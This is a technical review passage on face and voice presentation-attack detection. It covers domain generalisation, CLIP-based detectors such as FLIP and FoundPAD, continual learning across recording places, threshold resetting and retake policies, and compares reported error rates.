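SOTERIA includes attacks in both normal and low light, so it could be used to test whether darkness makes attacks harder to detect. However, Ramoly and colleagues break down the detector's errors only by attack type. They do compare the two lighting conditions for a face recogniser, which accepted attacks almost equally often in both.

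When new recordings are too expensive, developers can alter existing ones, as voice researchers do when they add noise or apply impulse responses. This needs no recordings from the new condition, but it only covers changes that someone thought to simulate.

### Removing information about the source

Researchers call a set of recordings with similar capture conditions a domain, and often treat each dataset as one. *FoundPAD* (Ozgur, Caldeira and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of preparing for a new domain. Domain adaptation uses labelled recordings from the old domain and unlabelled ones from the new. Domain generalisation uses labelled recordings from several old domains and none from the new one, in the hope that whatever works in all of them will work elsewhere.

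A common method of domain generalisation trains three networks together. The first, f, turns a recording x into features z = f(x). The second, c, uses z to predict the label y, live or attack. The third, s, is an adversary that uses z to guess the source d, such as the dataset or phone. The objective is

min over f and c, max over s: L_label(c(z), y) − λ × L_source(s(z), d)

where each L is a prediction error and λ sets the importance of the second. The adversary tries to identify the source, while f tries to produce features that reveal the label but not the source. If f succeeds, a recording's score no longer depends on which of the training sources it came from, which prevents score shifts between them.

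Information theory shows when this fails. Let H(y|z) be the uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known, and I(d;z) the information that the features carry about the source. If c and s do their jobs perfectly, f minimises

H(y|z) + λ × I(d;z)

apart from a constant. Now take the earlier two-phone laboratory, with all live recordings from phone A and all attacks from phone B. Knowing the source is then the same as knowing the label, so I(d;z) = H(y) − H(y|z), and the objective becomes

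(1 − λ) × H(y|z) + constant

No value of λ removes information about the phone from the features while keeping information about the attack. If λ is below 1, the best features are those that predict the label most accurately, so the network can rely on the phone without limit. If λ is above 1, the best features contain nothing about the label, and the detector is useless.

A weaker correlation between source and label causes the same conflict, but less severely. The adversary can be applied to live recordings and attacks separately, but only if every source contains both. In MAVS, all the replays went through one phone, so the other four phones have no replays to compare. The four standard face datasets suit adversarial training better because each has roughly three to five times as many attacks as live images, so the source is only weakly related to the label.

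The method also fails when all the sources share a condition. If every training recording comes from a bright room, brightness doesn't help the adversary tell the sources apart, so nothing discourages the detector from using clues that vanish in the dark. Adding more bright datasets wouldn't change this.

Ozgur and colleagues list results for the usual test, which holds out each of the four standard datasets in turn. An ordinary neural network had an average HTER of 32.05%. MADDG, an adversarial detector from 2019, had 23.07%, and SSDG-R, a 2020 detector that hides the source of live faces only, had 11.29%. The underlying networks also differed, so adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement.

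### FLIP and FoundPAD

Attack datasets are small, so many recent face detectors start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general patterns from a large collection of data. A popular choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images to give each image and its caption similar features.

Srivatsan, Naseer and Nandakumar (2023), in *FLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP to compare a face with short descriptions, such as "This is a real face" and "This is an example of a spoof face". They averaged the features of six descriptions for each class, and calculated

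p(live) = e^(sim(x, live)/T) ÷ [e^(sim(x, live)/T) + e^(sim(x, attack)/T)]

where sim is the similarity between the image's features x and those of the descriptions, and T controls how sharply the result changes with similarity. The full version, FLIP-MCL, also learns to give consistent results for two altered copies of the same image.

FoundPAD uses only CLIP's image network and adapts it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the new weights are W + γBA, where γ is a constant. If W is 768 × 768, it has 589,824 numbers, but if B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, training adjusts only 12,288. This should preserve more of what CLIP learned in its original training. Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros (2025), in *Trade-offs in Cross-Domain Generalization of Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Biometric Applications*,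 warn that a fine-tuned CLIP may become too specialised and lose its ability to handle new domains.

Here are the HTERs on each held-out dataset. The first two rows are for Srivatsan and colleagues' comparison model, a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary labelled photographs (ImageNet).

| Detector | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet transformer | 1.58% | 5.70% | 9.25% | 7.47% | 6.00% |
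| Same, with five labelled samples from the test dataset | 3.42% | 1.98% | 2.31% | 7.34% | 3.76% |
| FLIP-MCL | 4.95% | 0.54% | 4.25% | 2.31% | 3.01% |
| FoundPAD, smaller | 20.95% | 4.89% | 10.45% | 6.19% | 10.62% |
| FoundPAD, larger | 16.90% | 6.00% | 9.90% | 5.87% | 9.67% |

FLIP had a much lower average error than FoundPAD, but it was also trained on CelebA-Spoof, a dataset of more than 600,000 images of about 10,000 people. So was the ImageNet transformer, whose average error was 6.00%. Replacing its ImageNet pretraining with CLIP's reduced the error to 3.48%, and adding the descriptions and consistency training reduced it only a little further, to 3.01%. FoundPAD, which was not trained on CelebA-Spoof, did no better than PDLE, whose average error was 8.9%.

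FLIP's average error is low, but it can still reject many genuine users. With the threshold set to let through 1% of attacks, it would reject 25% of live samples in MSU-MFSD, 15% in Replay-Attack and 8% in OULU-NPU, but none in CASIA-FASD. Srivatsan and colleagues attribute the rejections in MSU-MFSD to low resolution and changes in lighting. They attribute some of the missed attacks in Replay-Attack to poor lighting.

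FoundPAD's errors on MSU-MFSD come mostly from weaker separation between real and attack scores. The larger version's AUC there was 93.18%, which corresponds to an EER of about 15% if the scores follow bell curves. Its HTER was 16.90%, so the best threshold would remove only about 2 points of the error.

Pretraining does not always help either. The smaller network had a slightly lower average HTER when Ozgur and colleagues trained it from scratch (10.37%) than when they adapted CLIP (10.62%). For the larger network, adapting CLIP reduced the average HTER from 23.04% to 9.67%. But on CelebA-Spoof, the larger FoundPAD had an HTER of 43.0%, compared with 15.6% for the smaller one, so a ranking based on the four standard datasets can reverse on a fifth.

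Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, found another reversal. They used an iPhone 11 Pro in an office to film people wearing stretchy masks printed with someone else's face, then tested five existing detectors without retraining them. FLIP had a D-EER of 9.07%. CF-PAD, whose average HTER on the four standard tests is 11.57%, had a D-EER of only 1.95%. The phone, room and attack were all new, so the test doesn't show which of them caused FLIP's errors.

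### Newer detectors and a harder test

Several successors to FLIP try to describe faces more precisely. In *InstructFLIP*, Lin, Tseng and colleagues (2025) train a detector on a single domain, giving it separate instructions about content (signs of an attack) and style (the camera and surroundings). Because a single wording may suit some datasets better than others, *Multi-View Slot Attention Using Paraphrased Texts for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) uses several paraphrases of each description and compares them with individual patches of the face.

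*SLIP* (2025) trains a detector on live faces alone, so the detector doesn't depend on particular attacks. But without attacks for comparison, it may mistake irrelevant details of its training domain for signs of life. SLIP uses language guidance to counter this.

Reported errors have continued to fall. A benchmark website lists HTERs of 0.71% on Replay-Attack, 0.78% on CASIA-FASD and 1.67% on MSU-MFSD for CPG-PAD (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The website doesn't specify the training data for these figures, so they can't be compared directly with the table above.

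Detectors trained on only one dataset make much larger errors on others. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough*, adapted 32 pretrained networks in the same way, training each on one of the four standard datasets at a time. Most had an average ACER below 2% on the dataset used for training. On the other three, the averages ranged from 19.8% to 42.6%. Lorenz and colleagues also retrained FLIP-MCL on one dataset at a time, and its average error on the others was 22.9%. Srivatsan and colleagues had reported 4.84% for the same 12 pairs of datasets, but with CelebA-Spoof added to the training data each time. Varied data therefore probably accounts for much of FLIP's success, though the two studies may also differ in how they trained it and set its threshold.

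Bigger networks didn't reliably do better. One with 5.5 billion parameters had an ACER of 39.8% on new datasets, while a version of CLIP with 90 million had 21.8%. The choice of training dataset mattered more than size. The small CLIP network's average error on the other datasets was about 10% after training on Replay-Attack and about 33% after training on MSU-MFSD.

Lorenz and colleagues also plotted the features of three of the best networks. Images clustered by dataset rather than by whether they were live or attacks, and the researchers say this is why a threshold chosen on one dataset fails on another. But the plots don't establish that the threshold is the whole problem. Without an EER for each new dataset, readers can't tell whether the scores shifted or the networks became worse at separating live images from attacks.

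Asking a general-purpose model whether a face is real worked poorly. Nine models that handle images and text, with up to 32 billion parameters, had average ACERs of 35% to 50% without training for the task. The test used only one wording of the question and gave the models no examples. The SOTERIA project has also studied ChatGPT with and without examples in the prompt, according to Idiap's *Publications of SOTERIA sorted by first author*.

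### Adapting a detector after deployment

A few recordings from the new condition can help more than a better network. Five labelled samples from the test dataset cut the ImageNet transformer's average HTER from 6.00% to 3.76%, although its error on MSU-MFSD rose. About ten minutes of labelled recordings were enough to adapt a replay detector to a new microphone array.

A company can obtain unlabelled recordings more easily than labelled ones, since its customers produce them every day. Some adaptation methods adjust the detector until its features have the same overall distribution for the new recordings as for the training data. But most images in the standard face datasets are attacks, whereas attacks made up only about 5% of the commercial sessions in the SOTERIA study. Matching the two distributions exactly would give most live customers the features of attacks. The method therefore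 has to allow for the different proportions, which the company may not know.

Other methods keep most of the detector unchanged. *Trustworthy Face Recognition*, a doctoral thesis, removes the parts of a neural network that seem to respond only to a particular dataset. *Optimal Transport Guided Source Free Adaptation for Face Anti Spoofing* keeps the original network and adds a small adaptor, which can work with or without further training. It reports an average relative improvement of 19.17% in HTER over other recent methods. An improvement of that size would reduce an HTER of 10% to about 8%, so considerable error could remain.

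### Learning one place after another

A detector that adapts to one place may get worse in the places it was trained on earlier. Neri measured this with ReMASC in September 2026. In a setup called domain-incremental learning, Neri trained the detector M-ALRAD on the plaza, study room, lounge and car one at a time, without access to recordings from earlier places. Neri justifies this restriction by privacy, since voice recordings are personal data that a company may not be allowed to keep.

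Four places can be arranged in 24 orders. Neri trained the detector in every order with five random starting points, for 120 runs per method, and compared four methods:

- Plain fine-tuning continues training on each new place with no protection for the old ones.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to weights that mattered in earlier places. It adds a penalty of (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* its value after the previous place and Fᵢ an estimate of its importance.
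- Gradient projection memory (GPM) allows only those changes that point in different directions from the ones important to earlier places.
- Neri's own method, the task-specific beamformer (TSB), gives each place a separate network for combining the microphones, then freezes it. All places share one classifier, and the detector averages the results from every combining network, so it doesn't need to know where it is.

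To calculate forgetting, Neri takes the detector's final EER in each of the first three places, subtracts the lowest EER it had reached there before the last step, and averages the three differences.

| Method | Average EER after all four places | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 24.09% | 18.79 points |
| EWC | 23.61% | 10.18 points |
| GPM | 24.15% | 18.45 points |
| TSB | 23.06% | 17.77 points |

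EWC nearly halved the forgetting but barely changed the final average, because it also made new places harder to learn. When the detector first learned a new place with EWC, its EER there was 5.12 points higher than that of a detector trained only on that place. With plain fine-tuning, it was 3.42 points lower. TSB's improvement in the final average was statistically significant but only about one point.

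The last place in the sequence affected the error rate far more than the method did. The average EER was 19% to 21% when the lounge came last and 28% to 33% when the car did. The first place made almost no difference. Neri suggests that the detector adapts too closely to the car's unusual engine and road noise. A company could therefore avoid putting its most difficult setting last, but it can't always choose the order in which customers take a device to new places.

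Because these are EERs, forgetting here means that the detector has become worse at separating genuine recordings from attacks in the old places, and setting a new threshold for each place wouldn't fix that. The true errors may be somewhat higher, since Neri chose the best stage of training by its EER on held-out recordings that were apparently also used for testing.

Training on several places at once seems to work better than training on them in turn. When M-ALRAD was trained on three places together and tested on the fourth, its EER averaged about 18% over the four arrays. That is lower than its 24% after training on all four places in turn, though the 24% comes from only one array. A company may do better to keep its old recordings and retrain on old and new ones together, if the law and its customers allow it.

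### Resetting the threshold

Choosing a new threshold is the easiest remedy because it leaves the detector unchanged, and in the earlier example it fully corrected for the score shift. But finding the right threshold requires scores for attacks as well as for live people.

A company can record its own staff in the new conditions and set the threshold to reject 1% of them, but it can't tell from live scores alone how many attacks will pass. In the worked example, live scores followed N(1,1) after both the score shift and the loss of separation, so the company would choose a threshold of −1.33 in either case. With that threshold, 4.7% of attacks would pass after the score shift and 63% after the loss of separation.

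Using unlabelled customer traffic to set the threshold is more dangerous. Suppose 5% of presentations are attacks, and the system lowers its threshold until it rejects only 1% of all presentations. After the score shift in the example, nearly all the rejected presentations would be attacks, but about 80% of attacks would pass. An attacker could also submit many obvious fakes to push the threshold down further.

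A separate threshold for each phone would correct shifts between phones, but an attacker can choose whichever phone is easiest to fool. A separate threshold for dark pictures has the same weakness.

### Asking for another sample

A retake can recover detail that no training method or threshold can. If noise has hidden the texture of someone's skin, turning on a lamp lets the camera record it, and moving away from traffic lets the microphone record a voice more clearly. A retake won't help if the cause is an unfamiliar phone or microphone, and it may not help much if the light stays the same. Staff in the Homeland Security test could ask for another picture, but Howard and colleagues still found more rejections in low light.

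The cost to security depends on when the system asks. If it offers another attempt after the detector rejects a sample, attackers get another attempt too. With k independent attempts,

live people rejected = BPCER^k

attacks accepted = 1 − (1 − APCER)^k

If attempts were independent, allowing three at a BPCER of 10% and an APCER of 5% would reduce rejections of live people to 0.1% but let 14.3% of attackers through. In practice, they aren't independent. An honest user in a dark room may fail three times for the same reason, while an attacker can change the angle of the screen each time, so the benefit to users may be smaller than these figures.

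A quality check that runs before the detector avoids much of this problem. When a picture is too dark or blurred, the system discards it unscored and takes another, whether or not the face looks real. The attacker then gets no extra chances to pass and learns nothing about the detector.

The check can still turn honest people away. Suppose 1,000 live customers try to open an account at night, the check requires a better picture from 200 of them, and 50 of those give up. If the detector then rejects 1% of the remaining 950, its BPCER is 1%, but about 6% of customers have failed to open an account. The ISO standard's non-response rate should include those 50 if the evaluator counts an unanswered request as a non-response.

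Those customers may not be a random sample. In one test, FLIP wrongly rejected some live people in dark surroundings and some with darker skin. A check that measures the brightness of the face instead of the room could require more retakes from people with darker skin, even in good light.
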